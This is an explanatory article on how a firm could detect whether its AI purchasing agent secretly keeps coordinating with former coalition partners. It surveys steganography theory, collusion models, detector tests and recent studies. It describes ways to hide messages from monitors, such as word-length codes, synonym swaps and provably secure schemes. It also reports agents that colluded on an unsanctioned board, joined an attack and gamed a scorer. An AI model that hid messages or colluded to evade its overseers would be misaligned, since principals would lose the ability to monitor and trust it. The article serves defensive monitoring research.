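# How to tell whether an AI agent that has left a coalition still communicates with it in secret

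## What a separated agent may still share with its former partners

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone, such as reading documents, writing messages, placing orders or running code. The person or organisation it should serve is its principal. Agents of different principals often work together, and they form a coalition when they pursue a joint aim under common rules. An agent separates from the coalition when its principal leaves and it goes back to serving that principal alone.

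In an invented case from purchasing, six firms let their buying agents pool orders to get better prices from the same suppliers. One firm leaves, closes its agent's access to the coalition's workspace and gives the agent new instructions. But the six firms still share a warehouse, so the agent has to keep writing to its five former partners about delivery slots and pallets. It sends them about 40 messages a week in total, each roughly 500 bytes long. An employee could read all 20 kilobytes in a quarter of an hour.

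The firm's problem is hard because a valuable secret can be tiny. Sending the highest price the firm would accept, picked from 1,024 possible levels, takes ten bits, and the week's messages contain 160,000 bits. The firm wants to know whether its agent still coordinates with the other five, and whether the messages about pallets are part of that coordination.

### The prisoners and the warden

Gustavus Simmons described a simple version of this situation in his 1984 paper *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel*. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them write to each other on condition that he reads every letter, because he hopes to deceive one of them with a forged letter. The prisoners accept, and try to plan the escape inside letters that the warden finds harmless. Because they expect forgeries, they also need a way to authenticate what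 they receive, and Simmons showed that the authentication data could itself hold a hidden message. Steganography is the practice of hiding one message inside another so that an observer does not notice that anything is hidden.

The principal, here the purchasing firm, is in the warden's position, but two differences make its task harder. The warden holds both prisoners, whereas the firm controls only one agent. The other five belong to other firms, which may not want to help. The warden also knows that his prisoners want to escape, while the firm does not know whether there is a plot, and all 40 messages may well be ordinary business about pallets.

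### A formal model of secret collusion

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) turned the prisoners' story into a model for networks of AI agents. Every group of agents has a channel, and all members receive each message on it and know that the others have received it too. A monitor, which may be a person, a program or both, watches for unwanted behaviour. The weakest monitor only reads the channels. A stronger one also sees each agent's internal state and can run a copy of the agent to see how it would respond. An active version of the weaker monitor can add messages to the channels, and an active version of the stronger one can also alter the agents' states. The agents may encrypt what they send as long as the monitor can decrypt it, so openly encrypted text is not the concern.

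Motwani and colleagues gave their monitor access to every channel. The purchasing firm can see only the channels that include its own agent, not the messages the other five send each other. If the firm runs its agent's model on its own machines, it can also inspect that agent's internals, but if it rents the model from a provider, it may have little beyond the messages.

The sender in the model has a secret $m$, and the receiver forms an estimate $\hat{m}$ of it from the messages. A hidden channel exists when the mutual information $I(m;\hat{m})$ is greater than zero, meaning the estimate depends statistically on the secret. The messages also have to look as if they came from the cover distribution, the probabilities with which an honest agent would send each message in that situation, because a message that an honest agent would almost never send is suspicious.

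Sender and receiver must agree on three things for this: which secrets they may want to send, a rule for encoding them, and a rule for decoding. If their common knowledge contains exactly one choice of each, the channel is ready at once. Otherwise each has to guess the choice that the other will guess, much as two people who lose each other in a foreign city may both walk to the main station. Motwani and colleagues require the agents to reach this agreement without communicating. Former partners are better placed. They could have settled all three points while the coalition lasted, when contact between them was legitimate, and a separated agent therefore starts ahead of a stranger unless the separation also removed what it had learned. (That is an inference from the model and not a result in the paper.)

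How much the two must share depends on how well they want to hide their messages. Altering an existing text takes only a common alphabet and the rules for encoding and decoding. Methods proven secure against a monitor with limited computing power also require the same sampling temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words) and either public keys or a shared random number generator. The most demanding methods, whose output no reader can tell from honest text, require a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the secret and can be used only once. A pad left over from the coalition would eventually run out, unlike a short reusable key.

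### When hiding pays

Motwani and colleagues also work out when an agent gains by colluding in secret. They split its objective into two parts, $J = g + h$, where $g$ is the primary goal (cheap supplies, say) and $h$ covers the conditions on how the agent may reach it. The agents can behave normally, collude openly or collude secretly. If both kinds of collusion improve $g$, and $h$ falls only when somebody catches the agents, then secret collusion gives the gain without the penalty and beats both alternatives. The paper also ranks normal behaviour above open collusion, which requires the further assumption that the penalty is larger than the gain.

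The argument assumes that secret collusion is safe from discovery. If the monitor instead catches it with probability $p$, and the gain is $G$ and the penalty $P$, hiding is worthwhile only while $G > pP$. When the penalty is twenty times the gain, a monitor that catches the agents slightly more than one time in twenty is enough to make secrecy not worthwhile. A principal can therefore get some protection from a mediocre test, provided that the agent responds to penalties as the formula assumes. Whether a given language model does so is an empirical question. The argument also doesn't require an agent that intends to deceive. Motwani and colleagues point out that optimisation towards a badly specified objective is enough.

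Separation tends to change $h$ but not $g$. The purchasing agent has a new rule to serve only one firm. But if its operators still score it on the price it pays per unit, and all six buyers pay less when they don't bid against each other, the gain from coordinating is the same after separation as before.

### Three findings from 2026

Three results from 2026 bear on whether agents have the means to communicate secretly, which is a separate question from whether they have a motive. No experiment on agents that had actually separated seems to have been published by October 2026, so the results apply to the purchasing case only by inference.

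*Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, September 2026) reported that some pairs of agents, after interacting repeatedly, came to read in each other's messages what others missed. The pairs stayed in contact and shared a reward throughout, and nobody changed an agent's loyalties partway, so the experiment doesn't show how long such an understanding would survive once the reward was gone. The effect also varied a great deal between models, and some pairs never did better than guessing. The most useful result for a principal comes from a control, in which a reader given the same messages without the shared history was right about 26% of the time, compared with 25% for blind guessing.

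*How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?* (Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues, October 2026) showed that models could recover most of the 50 short messages that another session had hidden in pictures on request, with no code agreed in advance. A fresh session of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 recovered 39 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recovered 44 (Dellinger, 2026, *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars*). When Astra hid the messages, Fable recovered 42 (Clubic, *Une IA d’Anthropic cache un message dans les étoiles*).

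This is evidence of ability, not inclination, because the researchers had asked for hidden messages. The reading models also knew there might be something to find. Dellinger writes that their instructions told them to look for hidden messages, while Clubic reports that the prompt told them to assume nothing, though the question itself gave the possibility away. Without such a hint, models may not notice anything. A message that a rival company's model can decode is also hardly private, because the principal's monitor could decode it too. According to Clubic, the researchers saw no immediate danger because anyone watching the reading model's tool use would see it decoding. The purchasing firm could watch its own agent this way, but not the former partners, which would do the decoding if the firm's agent were the sender.

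The third finding concerns a real incident, described in Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents running in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and some 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, investigated with two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total, according to the opening of their report on beSpacific (2026), and OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts.

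These agents were forming a coalition rather than leaving one, and their board was a working link that OpenAI had not sanctioned. The incident therefore does not show what remains once a link is gone, but it does give a principal a reason to check that the link is gone before looking for anything subtler. The agents put much effort into making their cheating look legitimate to an automatic scorer, but Greenblatt writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

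### What outlasts the official link

Closing the coalition's workspace removes none of the five things below, each of which could serve as a shared secret or as a substitute for one. Motwani and colleagues distinguish local knowledge, which is in the text a model receives as input, from global knowledge, which is in its parameters (or weights), the numbers that training has fixed. Roughly speaking, a principal can delete local knowledge but can only replace global knowledge.

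The simplest thing the agent may still share with its former partners is a key, a string of characters that may be saved in its notes, a file or a prompt. Revoking the agent's coalition password doesn't remove the key, and the agents can use it without an account. If the principal finds and deletes every copy on its side, the agent can no longer encode messages with the key, so its former partners can't use their copies to read new messages from it.

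A memory that only the agent and its former partners share can serve as a secret key, even if nobody created it for that purpose. Suppose the six agents had a dispute over a late shipment in March, which ended with all of them refusing the supplier's offer. If the separated agent later remarks that the current delay "resembles the one in March", a former partner might understand that it should refuse again, without the firm noticing. Deleting the memory removes this key, but it also removes what the agent knows about suppliers, which may be much of the agent's value. Summaries that the agent wrote for itself before the deletion are also worth checking, because they may preserve the memory.

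Learned conventions are habits of wording and interpretation that develop through repeated contact. If they are stored in the agents' saved histories, deleting those histories should help, and the result of Dineen and colleagues that readers without a history fall to chance supports this. Communication also fell when the experimenters kept the *sender's* history empty, but it stayed above chance. A purchasing firm that wipes its own agent's history may therefore do more to stop the agent from understanding its former partners than to stop them from understanding the agent. This inference is uncertain because Dineen and colleagues kept the sender's history empty from the start, rather than erasing it after a convention had formed. Deleting only old records is unlikely to be enough, since in their tests the last eight exchanges helped a reader nearly as much as all sixty. If the agents trained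 together, some of the convention may also be stored in the weights, which deleting files does not change.

A separated agent may also share model weights with its former partners. If all six firms rent the same model, the copies have the same tendencies, and one copy may be good at anticipating another. Cutting the link does not change this, so the principal would have to switch models. It is unclear how much shared weights matter. In the test with images, Astra read Fable's messages slightly better than a second copy of Fable did, so identical weights gave no visible advantage. This is weak evidence against the worry in general, because the test included only fifty messages and the task did not reward a private understanding.

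After a principal has deleted or replaced everything else that an agent shared with its former partners, they still have common knowledge of the world. Dineen and colleagues found that, for some kinds of message, agents without any contact already favoured the same interpretation, while for other kinds this gave no clear advantage. The agents in that comparison were copies of one model, so the agreement could have come from shared weights rather than shared knowledge. The principal cannot remove common knowledge without crippling the agent. But the principal has this knowledge too, so a monitor can also try any interpretation that all capable models would reach. Common knowledge therefore hides the former partners' messages much less well than a key or a memory that only they have.

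### Three kinds of coordination

Motwani and colleagues define collusion broadly as coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended. A principal who suspects collusion may suspect any of three different things.

The agents may agree openly, in words that anybody can understand, such as "We will stay below 40 a unit if you do." The firm can find such an agreement by reading its mail, but may miss it if, for instance, the agents used a channel that the firm did not know about, as with the board in July.

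A separated agent and its former partners may also use a private channel, meaning any way of passing information that only the intended partner can use. For example, a message may ask about a delivery slot while its wording also encodes the most the firm will offer. Motwani and colleagues use the term "secret collusion" only for this kind of communication. Because the words look innocent, the evidence has to come from the statistics of the messages, the reader's reactions, or the agent's internal workings.

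In the third kind, the messages really are neutral. Each agent avoids bidding against the others because it expects them to do the same, and to retaliate if it bids against them. This requires no code or promise. Motwani and colleagues cite simulations in which simple learning programs came to collude on markets without any explicit means of communicating, so the possibility is not far-fetched. A firm that correctly found all 40 messages clean would have learned nothing about this kind of coordination, because the evidence would be in the agents' actions.

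If the firm mistakes a shared incentive for a private channel, it may spend months rewording messages that never contained a hidden signal, while the bids continue as before. The remedy would be to change how the firm scores the agent.

### How to read the score of a test

Tests for hidden communication usually produce a score rather than a yes-or-no result, so somebody has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a monitor scores 1,000 messages from honest agents and 100 messages in which researchers have planted hidden content.

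| Suspicion score | Honest messages | Messages with a hidden part |
|---|---:|---:|
| High | 10 | 40 |
| Medium | 90 | 30 |
| Low | 900 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of honest cases that the monitor flags, and recall is the share of real cases that it flags. If the monitor raises an alarm only at a high score, the false-alarm rate is 1% and recall is 40%. If it also raises one at a medium score, recall rises to 70%, but the false-alarm rate rises to 10%. Recall means little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flags everything has a recall of 100%.

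AUROC summarizes a test's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that the test scores a random real case above a random honest one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the table, a real message with a high score scores above or ties with every honest one, while a real message with a low score can at best tie. The average over all pairs is about 0.82. Yet the same monitor misses 60 of the 100 real messages when its user tolerates one false alarm in a hundred, so a monitor with a good AUROC can still have poor recall at the only threshold its user can accept.

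Which threshold is practical for the principal depends on how often it has to act. If the purchasing agent hides something in one of the 40 messages it sends each week, the monitor catches that message with probability 0.4 at the strict threshold. The other 39 produce an average of 0.39 false alarms a week, so an alarm is about as likely to be false as true. At the looser threshold, the monitor raises an average of 0.7 true alarms and 3.9 false ones a week, so roughly 15% of alarms are real. If the agent hides nothing, the monitor still raises about 21 alarms a year at the strict threshold.

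## Searching the messages for hidden content

A principal that suspects its agent can start with the messages it already has. A program can test them for known codes, compare them with what an honest agent would write, or pass them to a language model for assessment. Over many weeks, the program can also check whether events follow the messages more closely than expected.

### Trying out known codes

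Some hiding places are easy to check. For instance, text can contain characters that don't appear on the screen, but a program can list them. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) hid messages this way in 160 responses, and a scanner flagged all 160 and none of the clean originals.

If the code is in the visible words, the program has to read some feature of the text as symbols and then translate them. For example, if words with an even number of letters stand for 0 and words with an odd number stand for 1, the sentence "Dock two can take seven more tall pallets" becomes 01101001, which is how computers store the letter "i". Every eight-word sentence gives some string of eight bits, and this one gives a letter by chance, so a single letter isn't evidence of a hidden message. A whole phrase would be hard to explain as an accident.

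In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) searched 7,200 texts for hidden phrases. They gave three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash) an everyday request, a secret phrase of one to four words, and one of six encoding rules. One rule turned letters into binary digits, and another made successive sentences begin with the letters of the phrase. The model had to answer the request and hide the phrase in its answer. A second instance of the same model, given the rule but not the phrase, then tried to recover the phrase. Separately, a program that was given the phrase checked whether it could be reconstructed from the text.

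The second instance recovered 4,821 phrases and the program reconstructed 4,037. The program found 168 phrases that the second instance missed, while the second instance recovered 946 that the program could not reconstruct and that did not appear openly in the text. The program therefore failed to explain about one in five successful transmissions, even though it had both the rule and the answer.

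The program would have done worse with its original list of patterns, which covered only the forms that the rules suggested, such as literal strings of zeros and ones. The researchers then read the texts and noticed that models had apparently put the symbols into word lengths and initial letters, which the instructions had not mentioned. They added six extraction procedures, which reconstructed the phrase in another 706 texts, 675 of them by Gemini. Under the binary rule, Gemini's second instance had recovered 331 of 400 phrases from texts in which the first version of the program found nothing. Tailor and colleagues don't claim that the models intended these patterns or used them for decoding. Still, the two instances evidently filled the gap in the rule in compatible ways, and former partners that once agreed on a rule might do the same.

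As a control, the researchers paired 1,500 of the texts with the wrong phrase, and the six added procedures produced no match. This gives a principal limited reassurance. The texts did not come from honest agents, so the result doesn't show how often the program would flag honest messages. The phrases were also long enough to make accidental matches very unlikely ("serene lakes", for example, takes 96 bits).

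The firm knows what to look for, because the secret is its own highest price, but that price takes only ten bits. Suppose that the firm's program has 25 methods of extracting ten bits from a message. Applying them all to the week's 40 messages makes 1,000 attempts, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing the right price by accident, so an honest agent's messages will produce about one match a week. Repeated matches are more informative if the highest price changes every week. Each method will match in roughly 4% of an honest agent's weeks, and the chance that at least one of the 25 will match three weeks in a row is about 0.1%. This test works only if the agents keep using the same code and one of the 25 methods can read it.

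A list of search words can miss messages even when nobody is hiding them. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, analysed the logs of a small German wiki that thousands of agents, which called themselves OpenAI models, used as a message board in mid-2026. A search for general words such as "message", "send" and "reply" found communication in 33 of 13,692 revisions. After sampling the raw posts and adding words the agents used, such as "relay" and "cohort", Murtuza found it in 4,320. The purchasing firm should likewise read a good part of its agent's mail before it writes a search list, then test the list on messages it did not use to write it.

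### Encoding, decoding and acting

The disagreements between the program and the model show why a principal should test separately whether a text contains a message, whether the partner can read it, and whether the partner acts on it.

If the firm asks a language model to decode the mail and the model finds nothing, the model may just be bad at decoding. Tailor and colleagues gave three models the same 158 texts, each with a phrase hidden in its word lengths. Gemini recovered 157 phrases, GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Claude Haiku one. Finding the symbols seems to have been harder than translating them. On another 72 texts, GPT-5.4 mini reconstructed every message when the researchers supplied the right symbols, but only 29 when it extracted the symbols itself. So it makes sense to have a program extract the symbols and ask a model only whether the result means anything.

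A successful decoding can also mislead, because the model may have guessed part of the message. When the researchers changed a single character of the hidden phrase in 58 texts, Gemini still returned the original phrase 44 times and the altered one only four times. For example, it decoded "meeia molds us" as "media molds us". When they replaced the whole phrase, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. The model probably corrects what it reads to something more plausible, although the experiment doesn't establish this. Similarly, a former partner that names the firm's highest price could have combined a few hints with a good guess about the market.

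The experiment did not test whether a recipient acts on a message. If the firm finds its highest price encoded in outgoing mail week after week, it has evidence against its own agent, even if no partner ever decoded the price. But the firm starts losing money only when a partner uses the price. A partner's suspiciously good bid is weak evidence against the agent until the firm has ruled out other sources for the partner's information.

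### Comparing the text with honest text

A monitor that doesn't know the code can still ask whether an honest agent would have written the message. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of message $x$ under the cover distribution, and $Q(x)$ the probability that an agent with something to hide writes it. The likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

A likelihood ratio above one is evidence that a message has hidden content, and a ratio below one is evidence that it doesn't. If the messages are independent, their ratios can be multiplied. When the distributions of messages with and without hidden content are both known, no other test of the same text has higher recall at the same false-alarm rate.

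Suppose that each message to the warehouse partners mentions a delivery "slot" or a delivery "window". An honest agent writes "slot" 80% of the time. An agent that hides a message by using "slot" for 0 and "window" for 1 writes each half the time. The hiding agent is therefore 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as likely as the honest one to write "window", and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times as likely to write "slot". A single "window" doesn't prove that the agent is hiding a message. But over 40 messages, the hiding agent will write "window" about 20 times, and the product of the ratios will be about 7,500. The honest agent will write it about eight times, for a product of about 1/2,200.

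Relative entropy measures how far apart the two distributions are on average:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

In the example, the relative entropy is $0.8\log_2 1.6 + 0.2\log_2 0.4 \approx 0.28$ bits. Each message from an honest agent provides this much evidence of honesty on average, so 40 messages provide about 11 bits. The relative entropy is zero only if the two distributions are identical, which some codes provably achieve. The ratio is then one for every message, and the test cannot detect the code.

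An agent can also stay close to the cover distribution by sending less. If it needs only ten bits a week and writes honestly in the other 30 messages, "window" appears about 11 times a week instead of eight. An honest agent reaches 11 in about one week out of six, so the firm could not act on a single week's count. Over a year, though, the surplus grows to about 156, against a normal fluctuation of 18, so a firm that keeps its records can detect the agent, provided the agent uses the same two words all year.

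In practice the firm won't know $Q$, because it doesn't know the code. Detectors therefore tend to measure how improbable the text is under a language model and learn from examples which kinds of improbability suggest a hidden message. Dimgba and Williams built a detector that relied mostly on such measures, trained it on clean and encoded responses from the same two models, and tested it on topics absent from the training data. Its AUROC was 0.986 for a code that put a bit into every token (a word or part of a word), but 0.725 for one that only swapped a few words for synonyms.

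The difference is larger at a threshold that keeps false alarms low enough for the firm. When the detector flagged one of 104 clean responses, it caught 51 of the 104 responses with the first code and one of the 104 with the second. A looser threshold caught at least 72 of the second group, but it also flagged 35 clean responses, which would mean 13 or 14 false alarms a week in the purchasing example. Training a separate detector on the synonym code alone barely helped (0.74), so the signal appears to be weak. That code carried one to four bits per response, so the firm's price would fit into three to ten messages. A small secret can therefore be sent in a code that the strict threshold almost always missed. A real principal would probably do worse, because it would have no examples of the partners' code to train on.

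Searching for hidden content would also require a sample of honest text. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out that this requirement is circular for language models' written reasoning, because one must already know which texts hide something to collect harmless examples. They add that normal text differs between models and training methods, so a sample from one model may not suit another.

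The same difficulty arises with a separated agent's messages. Mail from the coalition period matches the topics and recipients best, but it may already contain the code. If the agents used "slot" and "window" equally often then because the words were a code, the firm will treat equal use as normal and miss it. Mail from before the coalition avoids this problem, if the firm has any, but the agent may have run on an older model and written about other things. The agent's current messages to companies that were never in the coalition come from its current model, but their style may differ for reasons unrelated to a code.

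The firm could also give a fresh copy of the model the same tasks, without the agent's memory, and record what it writes. This produces as many examples as the firm wants, and they can't use a code that exists only in the agent's notes, though they could still use one stored in the model's weights. The copy also knows less about the suppliers than the agent does, so it will write somewhat differently even if the agent is honest. None of these samples is certain to be free of hidden messages, but they would be unreliable for different reasons, so a deviation from both the old mail and the fresh copy's writing deserves more attention than a deviation from only one.

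### Asking a language model for an opinion

A much easier method is to show each message to a language model and ask how suspicious it looks. The model needs no list of codes, and it needs no sample of honest text until someone has to choose a threshold. It can also recognise an openly stated agreement and explain its verdict to an employee. Anwar and colleagues object that suspicion is a poor guide to hidden messages, since a text containing one can look entirely normal and an odd text may only reflect a quirk of training.

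Measurements support the objection. Tailor and colleagues had a judge rate texts from 0 to 10 without telling it the secret phrase or the rule, and compared the ratings with those of honest answers to the same requests. Two groups of Gemini's texts followed the same binary rule but carried the digits in different features of the words. The judge's AUROC was 0.98 for one group and 0.72 for the other. The judge evidently reacted to the awkwardness of the writing, which depends on the code and only indirectly on whether there is a message.

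In a larger comparison of six models and eight rules, the AUROC was below 0.5 in eight of the 48 combinations and fell as low as 0.22. In those eight, the judge tended to rate the honest answers as more suspicious than the encoded ones. The encoding models had been told to make their answers look normal and may have overdone it. Differences between the requests could also explain some of the effect, because the honest and encoded answers were not matched by request. A firm can't solve this by investigating the least suspicious messages instead, because it would then miss the codes that do make a text awkward.

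Covert contact can be hard to detect even when agents don't use a code. In *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026), language-model monitors with a false-alarm rate of 5% caught only 17% to 45% of the covert contacts that Gemini agents made without guidance on how to signal.

A judge that mostly answers 0, 1 or 2 also leaves the firm few thresholds to choose from. If 6% of honest messages score 4 or more and 0.5% score 5 or more, the firm can set a false-alarm rate of 6% or 0.5%, but not 1%. On this evidence, a judge is worth using to find open agreements, but the firm can infer very little about hidden ones from a low score.

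### Checking whether events follow the messages

Messages that look innocent individually may still predict what the former partners do next. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) presents a test based on this for organisations that, like the purchasing firm, share a platform but cannot look inside each other's models.

The monitor first collects records of many similar episodes, such as weekly tenders. For each one it notes what the agents wrote, which tools they called and when. It then estimates the mutual information $I(X;Y)$ between an agent's output $X$ and an outcome $Y$, such as the winner of the tender. Next comes a permutation test. The monitor computes some measure $g$ of how well agents and outcomes fit together, shuffles the agents' identities many times, and computes it again for each shuffle. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the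 mean and standard deviation over the shuffles, the result is

$$z = \frac{g_{\text{true}} - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

A large $z$ means it matters *which* agent did what. Three further measures cover unusual wording, timing and tool calls, and a classifier combines all five into one score. Ghanem wants the classifier tested on codes it was not trained on, and against an adversary that keeps changing its code in response. How well the design works is unknown, because Ghanem states that the numbers in the results are placeholders.

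To illustrate the shuffling, suppose that ten other firms could bid in a tender and five of them are former partners. After a certain message from the firm's agent, the five former partners stay out and the others bid. There are 252 ways to choose five firms from ten, so if being a former partner made no difference to whether a firm stayed out, the probability of a perfect match would be 1/252, or 0.4%. If four former partners and one other firm had stayed out instead, the probability of a match at least that good would be 26/252, or about 10%, so the result would be weak evidence.

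Even the perfect match doesn't prove a private channel. The former partners formed a coalition because they buy similar goods, so they may all stay out of the same tenders anyway. They also received the message, while the other five firms didn't. If it honestly reported that the shared warehouse was full, staying out was the sensible response. The firm can reduce the first problem by shuffling labels only among companies with similar needs. The second is harder to address, since useful messages are supposed to influence their recipients.

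Mistakes in the shuffling can produce a convincing false result, as Murtuza found with the wiki logs. The test counted pairs of edits that different agents made to the same page within a short time, and compared that count with the counts after shuffling the agents' identities. It gave a probability of about 0.0005, which looked like strong evidence of coordination. But the program had used the true identities to select the candidate pairs, keeping only those by different agents. All 2,286,667 candidates therefore counted as coordination before any shuffling, and no shuffle could produce a higher count. Murtuza noticed the mistake because the observed count equalled the number of candidates.

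The fix is to select pairs without looking at the identities and count afterwards. The corrected test was still significant, but in the other direction, because edits by the same agent clustered together. The agents' posts show that they were coordinating openly on the wiki, but the measure, which counted who edited a page soon after whom, didn't capture how they did it. A firm that gets an unremarkable result from a permutation test has therefore ruled out only the pattern it chose to count.

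The firm has to set the alarm threshold using honest episodes, and its choice of episodes matters a great deal. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) sets the threshold so that at most 1% of honest episodes raise an alarm, and includes honest groups that look like colluders. In some of these groups, the agents coordinate honestly in a private channel, or are told to collude and refuse. In others, they state a preference openly, or rising costs push them all towards the same choice. The purchasing firm would want to include weeks when the warehouse really was full. If it calibrates only on quiet weeks, its test may end up detecting shortages instead.

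The firm would also want records of many honest weeks. If it raises an alarm only when a week scores higher than all $n$ honest weeks on record, an honest week of the same kind has at most a $1/(n+1)$ chance of triggering it. A false-alarm rate of 1% thus takes 99 honest weeks, almost two years, and the stricter rate of 0.1% that Ghanem also proposes would take 19 years. The firm could collect a hundred cases within three weeks by counting single messages instead, but messages from the same week deal with the same shortages, so they amount to far fewer independent cases. It could also simulate honest weeks with fresh copies of the model, as long as the copies write messages and place orders much as an honest agent with the same experience would.

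## What no reader of messages can detect

A monitor can detect hidden content only if an agent that hides messages writes differently from an honest one. If the two write alike, comparing their messages with more honest mail won't help. Cryptographers have worked out how much a monitor can detect when the difference is small, and under what conditions a sender can remove it.

### A ceiling for every test

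Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, described the monitor's task as a choice between two hypotheses. Either a message comes from the cover distribution $P$, or it comes from $Q$, the distribution of messages with hidden content. A method of hiding is $\varepsilon$-secure if the relative entropy between the two satisfies

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) \le \varepsilon,$$

and it is perfectly secure if the relative entropy is zero.

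This limits the monitor because processing data cannot increase relative entropy. However elaborate a test is, it turns each message into one of two answers, alarm or no alarm. Suppose it raises an alarm for a share $\alpha$ of honest messages and misses a share $\beta$ of the messages with hidden content, so that its recall is $1-\beta$. The answers cannot differ more than the messages did, which gives

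$$\alpha\log_2\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha)\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \le \varepsilon.$$

If a monitor never flags an honest agent, $\alpha$ is zero and the inequality reduces to $\beta \ge 2^{-\varepsilon}$. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 bits, such a monitor misses at least 99.3% of the messages with hidden content. If it instead flags one honest message in a hundred, it still catches at most about 2.7% of the messages with hidden content.

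With $\varepsilon = 0$, the inequality holds only if recall equals the false-alarm rate. A monitor that flags 5% of honest agents' messages then also flags 5% of messages from agents that still communicate in secret. Every monitor's AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. A better language model or a faster computer would not help, because both kinds of agent send the same messages equally often.

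When $\varepsilon$ is small but not zero, the monitor gains by reading more messages. The relative entropies of independent messages add up, so if each of the purchasing agent's 40 messages a week provides 0.01 bits, the week provides 0.4 bits. A monitor that judges the week as a whole, again with a false-alarm rate of 1%, can then reach a recall of at most 28%. A year of mail provides 20.8 bits, and the inequality then no longer rules out near-certain detection, though the firm still has to find a test that comes close to the bound. If the method is perfectly secure, every message provides zero bits, so reading more doesn't help.

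### Monitors with limited computing power

An agent can evade a real monitor without perfect security. In 2002, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proposed a weaker definition that considers only tests someone could run in practice. *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024) states this definition in terms of a test's advantage, which is its recall minus its false-alarm rate. A method of hiding messages is secure if every test that runs in polynomial time has a negligible advantage. Roughly, this means that any test that takes a practical amount of time does hardly better than chance, and a longer key soon removes even that small advantage.

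Under this definition, $P$ and $Q$ may differ a great deal. A monitor with unlimited time could detect the difference by trying every key, but there are about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible 128-bit keys, and trying them all at a trillion a second would take about $10^{19}$ years. The definition even allows the monitor to choose the secret, so a firm that gave its agent an invented highest price and searched the mail for it would gain nothing by reading alone.

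Unlike perfect security, this guarantee depends on some mathematical problem being hard, and nobody has proved that the problems cryptographers use are hard. If somebody later solves the problem, the purchasing firm could find hidden content in mail it has kept, whereas no later discovery would help it against a perfectly secure method.

### What perfect hiding requires

*Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates a 2023 result by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues that a method of hiding a secret in text is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling of the secret and the text. A coupling is a joint distribution of two quantities that leaves the distribution of each one unchanged, so a monitor that sees only the text sees exactly the cover distribution.

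The sender therefore has to reproduce that distribution exactly. It must also share randomness with its partner, so that the secret looks like random noise to everybody else. Motwani and colleagues require a one-time pad for this purpose. Without shared randomness, a monitor that knew the method could decode the message as well as the partner could.

Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, named two ways to reproduce the distribution. The sender can know it exactly, or can draw honest texts without limit and pick suitable ones, which takes a lot of work. Ker doubted that exact knowledge was realistic and asked how anybody could tell that a real method was perfect. The objection is strong for photographs, since nobody has an exact formula for their probability. Filler, Ker and Fridrich concluded in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* that perfect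 methods for complex covers such as digital media will probably never exist.

This objection is weaker for language models, because a model calculates a probability for every possible next token. If an agent's text comes straight from a model, whoever runs the model can read the exact distribution instead of estimating it from examples. Whether the agent can also read it depends on how the agent is run. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) names two published methods, Meteor and Discop, that are provably secure with language models.

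### When the old keys are gone

Destroying the keys may not prevent this. Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2026 that, under stated cryptographic assumptions, agents can communicate secretly without having agreed on any secret in advance, and no efficient monitor can distinguish their conversation from an honest one. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) adds the condition that the messages must have enough entropy, meaning enough freedom in what the agents can plausibly write.

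If the purchasing firm has deleted every old key, it knows that its agent can't send new messages with those keys, but it can't rule out another private channel. Still, the deletion makes secret communication harder, because the agent and a former partner would have to set up a new channel under observation, and both would have to be willing and able to carry out the same demanding procedure. Part of that work would happen inside the firm's own agent, where the firm may be able to see it even if the messages look normal.

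Agents can also replace a lost key without cryptography. In one experiment by Dineen and colleagues, several pairs of agents that were given no code learned to pass on a confidential finding, even though they had been told not to disclose it and a monitor read every message. This doesn't make their messages undetectable in Cachin's sense, but a firm that deletes a key should also restrict the repeated contact through which agents could develop a new convention.

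### Knowing the messages but not the facts behind them

The theorems so far treat the secret as separate from the agent's work. But a purchasing agent's secret is usually a fact it needs for the work, such as the highest price or the firm's plans for the next tender. Pandey and colleagues studied this case and gave their auditor unusually good information. The auditor knows how often each private fact occurs, how an honest sender would write about it, how the receiver reacts, and which attacks are likely. It also knows the exact distribution of the messages sent, so having too few examples can't mislead it. The only thing it doesn't know is which private fact lay behind each message.

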